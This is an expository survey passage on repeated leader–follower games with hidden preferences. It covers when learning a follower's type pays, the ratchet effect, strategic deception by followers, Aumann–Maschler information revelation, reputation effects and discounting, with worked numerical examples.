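A small change to the pricing game makes learning profitable. Suppose the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, but may randomise among these prices, and the buyer decides before he knows which price was drawn. Her best unchanging strategy is to charge 22 two-thirds of the time and 61 otherwise, which gives an average price of 35 and earns her 23⅓ a round. In a two-round game, she does better by charging 61 first, then keeping that price if he buys and switching to the mixture averaging 35 if he refuses. The highest type gains 70 over the two rounds if he buys at 61 each time, but only 61 if he waits for the lower price. He therefore buys twice, the middle type buys once at an average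 price of 35, and the seller earns 26⅙ a round.

This policy works because she can't charge more than 61, so the highest type can reveal himself and still keep 35 a round. But the limit also costs her money, since without it she would charge 96 and earn 32.

Another of Albert and colleagues' examples can be described with a river warden and an angler. The warden gets 1 point if she is on the same bank as the angler and nothing otherwise. The angler's favourite bank is equally likely to be the north or the south. He gets 1 point if he is alone on his favourite bank, 0.5 if she is there too, and nothing on the other bank. Whatever fixed strategy she uses, the warden averages half a point a round, or T/2 over T rounds.

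Suppose she instead starts on the north bank and afterwards goes wherever he fished last. A northern angler who wants to be alone tomorrow has to fish in the south today, so he loses 0.5 by moving and gains 0.5 by being alone. If ties are broken in her favour, he stays in the north. She then meets a northern angler in every round and a southern one in every round but the first, so her total averages T − ½. If she follows his last move only 99% of the time, each angler strictly prefers to be honest, and she loses about 0.01 a round.

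Albert and colleagues report the same total for a different policy, in which the warden moves south permanently once the angler has fished there. That policy fails with three or more rounds, because an angler who prefers the north bank can fish in the south once and then have the north to himself for the rest of the game. The warden has to commit to ignoring all but the angler's most recent move, even though his first move would reveal his preference if he were honest.

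The definition also includes some games where there is nothing worth learning. In the two-round game from the first section, where the leader promises a reward, she earns 5⅙ a round with her best unchanging strategy and 5⅜ with her best policy. One of the two types always plays the same action, and she gets 5 from him whatever she does. She can therefore plan for the other type alone, and she would earn no more if someone told her the type beforehand. Albert and colleagues attribute the extra 5/24 to both learning and commitment, but all of it comes from the promised reward.

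### Using the information late

Albert and colleagues give a two-part condition that guarantees effective learning in a long enough game. First, some subgroup of types must have best responses to the leader's best unchanging strategy that don't overlap with those of the other types. Second, the leader's best strategy against this subgroup alone must differ from the one she uses against all types.

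If so, she can play her usual strategy in every round but the last and watch which set of actions the follower uses. If he has behaved like a member of the subgroup, she switches in the last round to her best strategy against that subgroup. Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that a reply from the wrong set lowers the follower's payoff by at least 0.1. An outsider who imitates the subgroup for 20 rounds loses at least 2 and can gain at most 1 in the last round. If she switched after a single round, he could lose only 0.1 and gain far more.

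Albert and colleagues' policy calls for the switch only if every earlier reply came from the subgroup's set, so a member whom the switch would hurt can prevent it with one false reply. Their proof shows only that he wouldn't want to reply falsely in every round. The leader can fix this by going by the majority of the replies instead. Either kind of pretence then takes at least ten false replies in 20 rounds and lowers the pretender's payoff by at least 1.

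A gain in one round out of 21 is small, and a leader who waited until the last round of a longer game would gain even less per round. But she can use what she learns for more rounds if she also watches for longer. With the same payoffs, she could watch for 2,000 rounds and use the information in the next 100, because 1,000 false replies would reduce the follower's total payoff by at least 100. If she keeps this ratio, her average gain per round stays the same in longer games, although she uses the information in only about 5% of rounds.

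The pricing game fails the condition because a buyer who values the item at 96 is indifferent between buying at 96 and refusing, so he shares a best response with the others. G1 and G2 fail it because both types of row player answer C with A. But the leader can still benefit from learning where the condition fails. The condition fails in the pricing game with restricted prices, and it fails in the example game when a is equally likely to be 1 or 3, because at p = 0.25 the second type is indifferent between Left and Right. In the example game, though, the cycle described in the previous section earns the leader more than any unchanging strategy.

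### How often learning pays

To find out how common such games are, Albert and colleagues draw the follower's payoffs at random, independently for each type. They assume that none of the follower's actions tends to be better than all the others, and that the leader has no action that is best whatever the follower does. They conclude that, for a fixed number of actions, the probability that a game fails their condition shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of types.

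The argument is that as the number of types grows, one action becomes unlikely to suit them all. But the condition requires two groups of types with no best response in common, and a type who is indifferent between two actions can link the groups, as in the pricing game. If the follower has only two actions, one indifferent type is enough to make the condition fail, however many types there are. The theorem is therefore less secure for followers with few actions than its wording suggests. The bound in its proof is also loose, at about 62% for 100 types and 6% for 1,000 when each side has five actions.

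The simulations are better evidence, because they check the condition directly. Albert and colleagues drew every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1 and counted how many games out of 100 met it. These are the counts when the leader has ten actions:

| Follower types | 5 follower actions | 10 follower actions | 15 follower actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 66 |
| 3 | 57 | 83 | 85 |
| 4 | 70 | 85 | 93 |
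| 5 | 79 | 93 | 99 |

Learning can also be worthwhile in games that fail the condition, so these counts are lower bounds. The rise from 33 to 99 comes partly from the follower having more actions. With the number of actions fixed at five, increasing the number of types from two to five raises the count from 33 to 79. Payoffs drawn from a normal distribution give a similar pattern.

The counts show only how often the leader gains. In random games with two types, ten leader actions and five follower actions, the leader earned 0.90 on average with the best unchanging strategy and 0.95 with the best three-round policy. Computing such policies is hard, since a ten-round policy in a game of this size has to specify what the leader does after each of about 2.4 million sequences of replies. Albert and colleagues' exact method took about an hour to compute a four-round policy and didn't finish a five-round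 one within three hours.

Real preferences probably don't resemble random payoffs. When payoffs are independent and the follower has 15 actions, two types have the same favourite reply to a given strategy only about one time in fifteen, so the leader can usually tell them apart. Real types tend to have more in common. Every buyer prefers a low price, and every taxpayer prefers a low tax. They also have the same reason to hide their preferences, because a buyer who reveals a high value will always pay more. In a random game, the follower's interests have no systematic relation to the leader's, so he may not mind if she recognises his type. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that if the random draw produced only pricing games, the leader would never gain from learning. Their results show that the No Learning Theorem doesn't extend to games in general, but they don't show how many of the games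 people play resemble pricing.

The gains also depend on the prior. Albert and colleagues contrast their results with work by Santiago Balseiro and co-authors on a leader who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. Under two assumptions that also hold in Albert and colleagues' games, that leader gains nothing by changing her strategy over time.

### Would it be easier to ask?

If the follower could tell the leader his type, she might not need to learn it from his actions. Albert and colleagues compare their policies with the best the leader can do by asking his type once and then keeping the same strategy. She first publishes a menu that lists, for each type he might report, the strategies she might play and the probability of each. He can report any type, so the menu must give him an incentive to report truthfully.

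In a long game, a policy without messages does almost as well as the best menu, or better. The follower can use his first few actions as a code for his type. If he has five actions, two rounds can identify any of 25 types. The leader then plays the menu's strategies for that type in the right proportions. Her average payoff falls short of the menu's by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, as long as some menu gives every type a strict reason to be honest.

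A leader can also learn things by watching that she couldn't learn by asking. The warden gains nothing by asking the angler which bank he prefers, because whichever he prefers, he would name the other if she acted on his answer. He can lie without losing anything, but to mislead her by his actions he would have to fish on the wrong bank and lose a morning's catch. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the leader who watches can keep adjusting and the one who asks can't. A leader who could both watch and ask would do at least as well as one who could do only one of them.

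Albert and colleagues also test a version of the game of chicken, in which two players want the same resource. The leader gets 1 if she uses it and the follower gives way, 0.5 if both give way, 0 if only she gives way, and −1 if neither does. An ordinary follower has the same payoffs, while an aggressive one prefers to use the resource whatever the leader does. The two types are equally likely.

Her best unchanging strategy is to give way two-thirds of the time, which earns her 1/6 a round, and asking doesn't improve that. Her best policy earns 0.5 a round in a two-round game and 0.611 in a five-round game. If she knew the follower's type and repeated her best strategy against it, she would average only 0.5, earning 1 against an ordinary follower and 0 against an aggressive one. At least part of the gain in the longer game therefore comes from her power to promise rewards and punishments.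 Albert and colleagues say that their experiments generally can't separate the effect of this power from the gain due to learning.

### Two standards of success

The claim that learning is usually worthwhile seems to contradict the claim that an information gap can persist forever. The table shows the leader's average payoff per round in several games. In G1 and G2, the leader is the column player, who can commit.

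| Game | Best unchanging strategy | Policy that reacts to replies | Best unchanging strategy for each type, if she knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing with values 8, 35 and 96 | 32 | 32 | 46.3 |
| Pricing with restricted prices, two rounds | 23.3 | 26.2 | 32 |
| Warden and angler, ten rounds | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Chicken, five rounds | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| G1 and G2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Albert and colleagues ask whether the second column of payoffs exceeds the first, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether a player can reach the third. The latter's theorems about the meta-game assume that neither player can commit. A leader's payoff from learning can easily exceed the first column and still fall short of the third. For example, in the pricing game with restricted prices, learning gives the seller about a third of what she would gain from knowing the buyer's value.

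Commitment alone doesn't guarantee the values in the third column either. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) proves that in some repeated games, a leader who can commit but doesn't know the payoffs gets little more than half of her single-round Stackelberg value. The proof, like the one for G1 and G2, uses a pair of games that she can't tell apart. Albert and colleagues' result therefore only partly answers whether interaction can replace knowledge, because it shows that the leader can usually recover something but doesn't show that she can recover everything.

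### What happens without commitment

A leader who can't commit will use whatever she learns about the follower's preferences as soon as it helps her. The follower expects this and hides what he can of them. Economists call the result the ratchet effect.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies a centrally planned economy in which a planner pays a firm a bonus for each unit it produces above a quota, without knowing whether its productivity is high or low. After the first period, she revises the terms based on the firm's output. She gives a low-productivity firm just enough to keep it operating, whatever she believes about it. A high-productivity firm earns more profit the more likely she thinks it is that its productivity is low. Its managers therefore have a reason to hold back output in the first period, so that she doesn't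 raise her demands in the second.

The planner can still learn the firm's productivity. Freixas and colleagues find that, to get the firm to reveal it, she may choose first-period terms that would be a mistake if there were no second period. They expect the bonus to be higher than it would be in a single period. Tirole and Laffont (1988) find the ratchet effect in a related two-period model, where the principal observes the agent's cost or profit but not his effort, and the agent can quit before the second period.

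The seller's losses are easier to calculate. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) reports earlier results on the pricing game without commitment, by Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole and by Klaus Schmidt. These show that the seller charges the lowest possible price in all but a fixed number of final rounds. With values of 8, 35 and 96, she would earn about 8 a round in a long game instead of 32. If a buyer who values the item at 35 showed that he would pay more than 8, she would charge him 35 from then on and he would gain nothing. If he passes for the lowest type, he gains 27 in every round at a price of 8.

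A promise weaker than full commitment recovers part of the loss. Devanur and colleagues study a seller who promises only not to raise the price after a purchase, as telephone companies do with annual contracts. When the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a seller with full commitment earns n/4 over n rounds, while one with this partial commitment earns roughly √(n/2). Without any commitment, her total earnings stay below a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds are played. Over 10,000 rounds, she earns 2,500 with full commitment and about 71 with the weaker promise.

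More patience doesn't solve the problem. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, study a firm that can offer only short-term contracts to a worker who alone knows how productive he is. As both become extremely patient, the firm offers productive and unproductive workers the same contract and never learns which it has if the worker is unlikely to be productive, but dismisses an unproductive worker at the start if he is likely to be productive.

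How much the leader can learn therefore depends on whether the follower believes her promises. Albert and colleagues consider commitment a reasonable assumption, and Vanunts and Drutsa say it matches practice in online advertising exchanges, where sellers announce their pricing algorithm in advance. Freixas and colleagues think planners usually can't commit. Parties who interact without contracts are closer to the planner's position, since nobody will enforce a promise about the last round. Learning is then safest where circumstances limit what the leader can do with the information, as the price limit of 61 did for the buyer who valued the item at 96.

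## When it pays to hide one's preferences

A buyer acts as if he had different preferences when he refuses a price he would gladly have paid, and so does a manager who holds back output. The No Learning Theorem and the example of G1 and G2 show that pretending in this way can make the other side's attempts to learn someone's real preferences worthless. How much the pretender gains depends on what he has to give up to be convincing and how much the other side learns despite the pretense.

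### Imitating another type

Suppose the follower in the example game has a = 1 and the leader uses binary search to find his threshold. If he answers honestly, she settles on p = 0.5, which earns her 3.5 a round and him 0.5. If he answers as a follower with a = 9 would, he plays Right only when p is at most 0.1. She then settles on p = 0.1, so her payoff falls to 3.1 and his rises to 0.9.

Pretending lowers his payoff while she searches. At p = 0.25, for example, he has to play Left, which earns him 0.25, when Right would have earned him 0.75. Over ten rounds of halving, he earns 4.8 as an impostor instead of the 5.5 he would have earned by being honest. He makes up the difference in two more rounds and gains 0.4 in every round after that.

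The more a follower exaggerates his a, the more he gets. If he imitates type b, he gets b/(1+b) a round whatever his true a is, so acting as if a were 99 brings him 0.99. The leader still gets at least 3, because every type answers Down with Right. If she understands these incentives and sees a follower behave as if a = 9, she can infer only that his a is at most 9, since no type gains by understating it.

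*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a similar trade-off. A regulator pays people to choose a sustainable alternative and bases each offer on her estimate of the person's profile. Someone who pretends to have another profile has to choose the alternative as often as a person with that profile would. He has to weigh the better offers this may bring against making choices he wouldn't otherwise make.

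### Which outcomes a deceiver can bring about

The leader in the example game knows everything about the follower's payoffs except *a*, which limits the lies she will believe. Birmpas and colleagues instead let the follower behave as if he had any payoffs he chooses. They prove that he can get her to an outcome exactly when it gives her at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself whatever he does.

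In the example game, the leader's maximin value is 2, which she gets by always playing Up. The follower can therefore bring about Up-Left by always playing Left, whatever she commits to. She concludes that he will never play Right, so her best commitment is Up. The table compares what each type can earn per round.

| True a | Honest follower | Follower who exaggerates a | Follower who acts out any payoffs | Leader's payoff in the last case |
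|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Nearly 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Nearly 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | Nearly 1 | 9 | 2 |

A follower with a = 3 or a = 9 gains most from the freedom to tell any lie. But the leader in the example game wouldn't believe the lie he would choose, because she knows from the start that he prefers Right when she plays Down. This knowledge protects her even if she learns nothing more about him.

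The follower can't push the leader below her maximin value, because she would switch to her safest strategy. To reach an outcome that gives her more than that, he could answer one particular strategy with the action he wants and every other strategy with whatever hurts her most. But there may be no real preferences that would produce such replies. As the section on best-responding followers explained, the regions where each reply is best must be convex and have flat boundaries, so a leader who mapped his replies might notice the deception.

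Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always find false payoffs that lead to the same outcome and keep his replies consistent. For some of the actions other than the one he wants the leader to expect, he sets his false payoffs to the negative of hers, as if he were her enemy. For the rest, he sets them too low to matter. He then adjusts the payoffs for the action he wants her to expect, so that this action is a best response to the strategy he wants her to choose, but not to any strategy that would earn her more with that action.

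The follower can compute his best lie quickly by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, for each of his actions and keeping the best answer. The false payoffs may leave the leader with several equally good commitments, and she might not choose the one he wants. He can remove such ties by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of his own payoff, unless two of her actions are equally good for her against one of his.

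However, he needs to know her payoffs to do any of this. If he knew as little about her preferences as she does about his, he couldn't calculate which lie to tell.

### What the leader can do about it

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a leader who expects the follower to deceive her. She announces in advance which strategy she will use for each type the follower might appear to be. The follower then picks one of these types and behaves like it throughout.

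In their main example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher attacks one of them. The ranger gets 1 for catching him in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if an attack succeeds. The poacher loses 1 if she catches him. He is equally likely to be type A, who gets 3 from a successful attack in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, or type B, who gets 1 in either area.

Against an honest type A, the ranger patrols area 1 three-quarters of the time, so he averages 0 in either area. He breaks the tie in her favour by attacking area 1, and she gets 0.5. Against an honest type B, she patrols each area half the time, and she and type B both get 0. Type A has a reason to imitate type B, because if she patrols area 1 only half the time, he gets 1 a round by attacking it. She then gets 0 against both types.

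The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time when the poacher behaves like type B. The real type B then prefers to attack area 2, and she loses about 0.005 as a result. To imitate type B, type A would also have to attack area 2, where he would lose 1/3 a round, so he does better to behave honestly and get 0. The ranger averages 0.2475 over the two types, while the best single strategy for both would get her 0.

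This policy works only if the impostor can never stop imitating the other type. If type A could behave like type B until the ranger stopped learning and then attack area 1, he would earn about 1 a round and she would average slightly less than 0. Gan and colleagues leave this case for future work, though they expect that a similar policy could still guarantee the leader what she would get from the best single strategy.

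Designing such a policy is much harder than finding a good lie. With N types, Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee the leader much more than 1/N of what she would get from the best policy, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. She can secure 1/N by designing her policy around one well-chosen type.

The problem becomes easier if there are only a few types, or if the leader makes honesty the best choice for every type and may randomise among several strategies, each with its own expected reply. Randomising means that a follower pretending to be another type can't be sure which action he will have to take to maintain the pretence. In one example with three types, it raises the leader's average payoff from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

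Gan and colleagues simulate random games to see how much deception matters in practice, varying how strongly the follower's interests oppose the leader's. A leader who naively trusted a deceitful follower usually earned almost as much as she would have with an honest one. Her losses grew with the number of types and shrank as the number of actions increased. Random games may understate these losses, though, because real types tend to share the same motive for hiding, as the previous section explained. Gan and colleagues also construct a game in which a trusting leader earns almost nothing and one who allows for deception earns 0.5.

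Some of the follower's lies even help the leader. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. An honest follower always defects, so both get −2. But when he acts as if he very slightly preferred mutual cooperation to defecting alone, the leader will commit to cooperating almost all the time, and both get about −1.

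The follower has to be careful not to pretend to value mutual cooperation too highly. In Gan and colleagues' version, he acts as if it were worth 1 to him. A leader who can randomise would then defect half the time, because the follower would still appear willing to cooperate, and the follower's real payoff would be −2 again.

### Lying to one's own agent

People increasingly use software to play repeated games for them. An advertiser, for example, tells a bidding program what he is willing to pay, and the program competes with those of other advertisers. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, assume that each program follows a no-regret rule and aims to maximise the payoffs its user reports. They find that users often do better by misreporting their payoffs, even though their programs then pursue the wrong goal.

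Suppose that the two players in the example game move simultaneously through such programs and that a = 1. If both are honest, their programs settle on Up-Left and the leader gets 2. Now she tells her program that Down-Left is worth 5 to her instead of 1. Up is then no longer always the better action for her program, because Down is better when his program plays Left often enough. In the long run, her program plays Up half the time and his plays Left a quarter of the time, which is the only equilibrium of the game she reported. Under her true payoffs, this earns her 3 on average.

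If she claims a much higher value for Down-Left, his program almost never plays Left, and her payoff approaches 3.5, her Stackelberg value. She can come close to her Stackelberg value against every type without knowing a, because her program ends up playing Up with probability 1/(1+a). Otherwise, his program would settle on one action. She can then work out a from how often her program plays Up. Giving a program a false goal and leaving it alone has much the same effect as a formal commitment, though neither player has made one.

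All this assumes that the follower is honest with his own program. If he tells it that a = 9, her program will play Up only a tenth of the time and he will earn about 0.9 instead of 0.5. As both exaggerate more, play approaches Down-Right, where she gets 3 and he gets 1. In Kolumbus and Nisan's version of the game, both users end up better off than if they had been honest.

Lying can also leave both parties worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose programs decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost truthfully to their programs, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. A firm that reports a cost of 3/8 while the other stays honest raises its profit to 1/32, because its program produces more and the other firm's program responds by producing less. But both firms have this incentive, and in equilibrium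 each reports a cost of 2/5, produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50.

In games like matching pennies, either user can gain by being the only one to lie, but when both choose their best lie, they earn exactly what they would have earned by being honest. The three cases differ in who benefits, but in each of them, an observer who took the programs' behaviour at face value would infer false preferences.

### Using a secret gives it away

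So far, the deceiver has gained by changing what the other side does. He may also know something valuable in itself that the other side doesn't, such as which of two games they are playing, but acting on that knowledge reveals it.

Aumann and Maschler pioneered the theory of this dilemma. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* collects five papers that they and Richard Stearns wrote between 1965 and 1968 during research on arms-control negotiations. The papers concentrate on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. One player knows which game has been drawn, while the other has only a prior over the possible games. Each player sees the other's actions.

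Renault's (2008) survey, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives a simple example. The informed player chooses Top or Bottom, and the uninformed player chooses Left or Right. The informed player gets 1 at Top-Left in game X, 1 at Bottom-Right in game Y, and nothing otherwise. The two games are equally likely.

Suppose he plays Top in game X and Bottom in game Y. In the first round, she can't know which game it is, so he has a 1/2 chance of winning. After that, she knows the game from his move, so she plays Right in X and Left in Y, and he never wins again. If he instead ignores his knowledge and tosses a coin every round, he has a 1/4 chance of winning each time. The two strategies are equally good over two rounds, but tossing a coin is better over more than two.

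The uninformed player in this theory doesn't see her own payoffs during the game. If she did, she could tell from her first loss which game she was in. Renault's example of unseen payoffs is a market where traders bargain over an asset whose final value they will learn only later. In this model, she therefore has less information than interaction alone usually provides, which makes it easier for the other player to hide what he knows.

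### How much to reveal

Sometimes the informed player does better by revealing his preferences than by hiding them. Suppose he loses 1 at Bottom-Right in game X and at Top-Left in game Y, and all other outcomes are worth 0. He should play Top in X and Bottom in Y. The uninformed player learns the game immediately, but she can't use the knowledge, because he gets 0 whatever she plays. If he hid the game by tossing a coin to choose his move, he would lose 1/4 a round on average.

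In a third game, he does best by revealing part of what he knows. These are his payoffs:

| | Left in X | Middle in X | Right in X | Left in Y | Middle in Y | Right in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If he reveals the game completely, she plays Middle in X and Left in Y, and he gets 0. If he reveals nothing, she plays Right, and his gains in one game cancel his losses in the other, so he gets 0 again. But suppose he picks Top with probability 3/4 in game X and 1/4 in game Y, picks Bottom otherwise, and then repeats the chosen action forever. When she sees Top, she assigns probability 3/4 to game X. Left now gives him 3 on average, while Middle and Right each give him 1. The same holds for Bottom with the games swapped, so he gets at least 1 a round whatever she does.

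Aumann and Maschler found one formula that covers all three cases. Let q be the probability the uninformed player gives to game X, and let u(q) be what the informed player would earn per round if he ignored his knowledge. In the coin-tossing example, u(q) is q × (1 − q), which is 1/4 when q is 1/2. The informed player can move her belief by making his actions depend on which game they are playing, and can produce any set of later beliefs whose average equals her starting belief. In the third game, he moves it from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, with equal probability.

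His payoff is then the average of u over the new beliefs. The most he can get this way is the value at q of the concave envelope of u, the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph of u and never bends upwards. It has the shape of a string stretched tight over the graph.

| Game | Reveals everything | Reveals nothing | Best policy | Height of the envelope at q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins at Top-Left or Bottom-Right | 0 | 1/4 | Reveal nothing | 1/4 |
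| Loses at Bottom-Right or Top-Left | 0 | −1/4 | Reveal everything | 0 |
| Three-column game | 0 | 0 | Reveal part | 1 |

In the first game, the graph of u is concave, so the string lies along it and he gains nothing by moving her belief. In the second, the graph dips below zero between its two ends, and the string runs straight from one end to the other. In the third, the graph has peaks at 1/4 and 3/4, and the string passes from one peak to the other above the dip at 1/2.

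The theorem is that this height is the value of the long game, meaning that he can guarantee that much and she can prevent him from getting more. The proof limits how far her belief can move. If her belief in game X starts at q, the squares of its changes add up to at most q × (1 − q) on average, however long they play. The average change per round therefore shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. The size of the change in any round measures how much his action in that round depended on which game they were playing. So in most rounds he acts almost as if he didn't know the game, and he can earn little more than u at her current belief.

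The proof also shows that, in the coin-tossing example, he can average at most 1/4 + 1/√T over T rounds, which is 0.35 over 100 rounds and 0.26 over 10,000. If he knows the game's length, he can average slightly more than 1/4 by using his knowledge only in the last round, when it no longer matters whether she finds out. The central step of the proof is that once the uninformed player's belief has almost stopped changing, the other player's knowledge hardly affects the rest of the play. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) applies this step to games with more general payoffs.

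She doesn't need to know his strategy to hold him to this value. Using a method by the statistician David Blackwell, she keeps track of what his average payoff from the actions so far would be in X and in Y. In the coin-tossing example, she chooses her actions to push both averages back towards 1/4 whenever either rises above it. She may never find out which game she is in, but not knowing loses her at most 1/4 a round in the long run.

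When both players have secrets, there may be no such value. Renault describes a game by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which one player can guarantee himself only −1/4, while the other can guarantee only that the first gets no more than 0. Where the payoff falls between these limits depends on which player has to choose a strategy first.

### When players know their own payoffs

In Aumann and Maschler's games, the uninformed player's own payoffs depend on the secret, so learning it changes what she wants to do. In the example game, however, *a* affects only what the follower wants. When players know their own payoffs and don't discount the future, hiding their preferences may gain them nothing they couldn't get by being open.

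For example, suppose that a is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the players move simultaneously, and they play Down-Right in every round. The leader gets 3 and the follower gets 1. If either deviated, the threats from the four-round cycle described earlier would limit the leader to 2 and the follower to 0.75. Neither gains by deviating, so they keep playing Down-Right and the leader never learns a.

Suppose he reveals a in the first round, as he did before that cycle, and they then play Down-Right. Their average payoffs stay the same. She knows his preferences but can't take advantage of them without triggering his threat. The follower facing the halving search had to hide his preferences because the leader would have raised p as soon as she learnt that she could.

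Koren in 1992 and Shalev in 1994 proved general results of this kind. *Bayesian repeated games and reputation* (2015) gives a version for two players who each know only their own payoffs. If each player has a punishment that works against every type of the other, then for every Nash equilibrium of the undiscounted game, there is another with the same payoffs in which both players reveal their types completely. The players may still hide their types, since an equilibrium in which they do so remains an equilibrium.

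The reason is that beliefs eventually stop changing. If two types of player remain indistinguishable in the long run, they must be behaving in almost the same way. Revealing a player's type therefore needn't change how that player plays, and the other player's payoff depends only on that play. This argument fails in Aumann and Maschler's games because the other player's payoff also depends on the first player's type.

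These undiscounted games may, however, have no equilibrium. *Bayesian repeated games and reputation* shows this for some games in which two players decide whether to contribute to a public good. Any equilibrium would have to give the same payoffs as one in which nobody gains by lying about his type, and in some games no arrangement satisfies every type of both players. Renault reports that an equilibrium always exists if only one player has private information. Sylvain Sorin proved this for two possible types, and Robert Simon and co-authors later proved it for any finite number.

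The result also depends on players caring only about long-run averages. *Bayesian repeated games and reputation* finds that it doesn't carry over to players who discount the future, even if they are very patient. For such players, Marcin Pęski's *Repeated games with incomplete information* (2014) describes all the equilibrium payoffs using equilibria in which players reveal information only a limited number of times. They may therefore never reveal some of their private information.

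Another approach is to look for equilibria that don't depend on what the players believe about each other. In these belief-free equilibria, a player has no reason to change her strategy even if she learns the other's type. Hörner, Lovo and Tomala (2009) identify when such equilibria exist, both for players who know their own payoffs and for those who don't.

### Reputations and how they wear off

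A leader may also want to hide her preferences. Suppose that in the example game without commitment, she meets a new follower with a = 1 in each round, and each follower sees all her past moves. Everyone knows that Up is better for her whatever the follower does, so the followers play Left and she gets 2. But suppose the followers think there is a 1% chance that she is a type who always plays Down.

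She can exploit this by always playing Down herself. A follower plays Left only if he thinks the chance of Down is at most one half. As in Kalai and Lehrer's proof, followers who start with a 1% belief that she always plays Down can make such a forecast at most six times, so at most six of them play Left. She loses at most 2 in each of those rounds compared with Down-Right, and earns 3 in all the others.

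Fudenberg and Levine proved a general version of this argument in 1989. In their model, a player faces a series of opponents who each play once and give some positive probability to her being a type who always plays a particular action. However small that probability is, if she is patient enough, she gets almost as much in any equilibrium as she would by committing to that action. Unlike in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the opponents here act on a false belief.

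The argument works only if there is a type who plays Down mechanically. *Trust and Betrayals* instead studies reputations in games where all types are rational and differ only in their preferences. It works out the highest equilibrium payoff for each type of a patient player whose opponents care little or nothing about the future.

Such a disguise can last forever if the followers see the leader's actions perfectly. A single Up would show that she isn't the unusual type, so she has a strong reason never to play it. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that if the followers see only a noisy signal of her actions, then under fairly general conditions they eventually become almost certain that she is an ordinary player.

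To see why, suppose her reputation were permanent. The followers would have to expect the ordinary type to behave just like the unusual one, since any lasting difference would eventually show up in the signals. But if they expected this, they would put a signal that looked like Up down to noise and hardly change their beliefs. She could then occasionally play Up, earn 4 instead of 3, and lose almost no reputation. The followers would foresee this, so they couldn't expect the two types to behave alike.

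A leader's reputation may take a long time to fade, and a patient leader can earn most of its benefit before it does. Noise can also help a player with a secret. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the uninformed player in Aumann and Maschler's theory with a series of short-lived players. The concave-envelope formula still holds if these players see past actions perfectly, but when they don't, the informed player can sometimes earn more than he could against a single long-lived opponent.

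## How impatience or a fixed learning rule gives preferences away

A follower who hides his preferences usually loses something now to gain more later. An impatient follower may not care enough about the later gain to accept the loss. A follower who uses a fixed learning rule never weighs the loss against the gain, because his rule ignores what his actions reveal. A leader can learn the preferences of either kind of follower, though how quickly depends on the follower's impatience or learning rule.

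### Waiting before using an answer

Economists measure impatience with a discount factor. A follower with a discount factor of 0.9 values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now, a payoff in the round after that at 81%, and so on. He may discount later payoffs because he is in a hurry or because he has a 10% chance of leaving the game after each round. An endless series of equal payoffs is worth as much to him as ten of them now, so his horizon is ten rounds. In general, the horizon H is 1 divided by (1 minus the discount factor).

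Suppose the leader in the example game knows that a is either 1 or 9, so her best commitment is either p = 0.5 or p = 0.1. She tests the follower once at p = 0.4. If a is 1, his honest reply is Right, which earns him 0.6. She then settles on p = 0.5, and he gets 0.5 a round. If he plays Left instead, he gets 0.4 in the test, but she then settles on p = 0.1 and he gets 0.9 a round. By lying, he loses 0.2 in the test round and gains 0.4 in every later round.

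If she acts on his answer in the next round, he gains by lying whenever his discount factor is above 1/3. But she can keep p at 0.1 for a while before acting. He gets 0.9 in each of those rounds whatever he answered, so the lie gains him nothing until she acts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain is worth 0.209 to him at the time of the test if she acts 28 rounds later, and 0.188 if she waits 29. A delay of 29 rounds therefore makes honesty the better choice for him.

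A follower with a = 9 has a different reason to lie. If he plays Right in the test, he gets 0.6 instead of 3.6. But if she then settles on p = 0.5 permanently, he can play Left and get 4.5 a round instead of 0.9. A delay of 24 rounds is enough to deter this lie, so 29 rounds deters both types from lying.

The table shows how the necessary delay grows with patience. The last column compares the leader with one who knows that a is 1.

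| Discount factor | Horizon in rounds | Delay needed | Leader's loss while waiting if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 528 | 211 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 7,598 | 3,039 |

Haghtalab and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the leader waits about H × log(H/ε) rounds before acting on each reply, the follower will never give up more than ε in one round to influence her. She can then treat him as a myopic follower who makes small mistakes.

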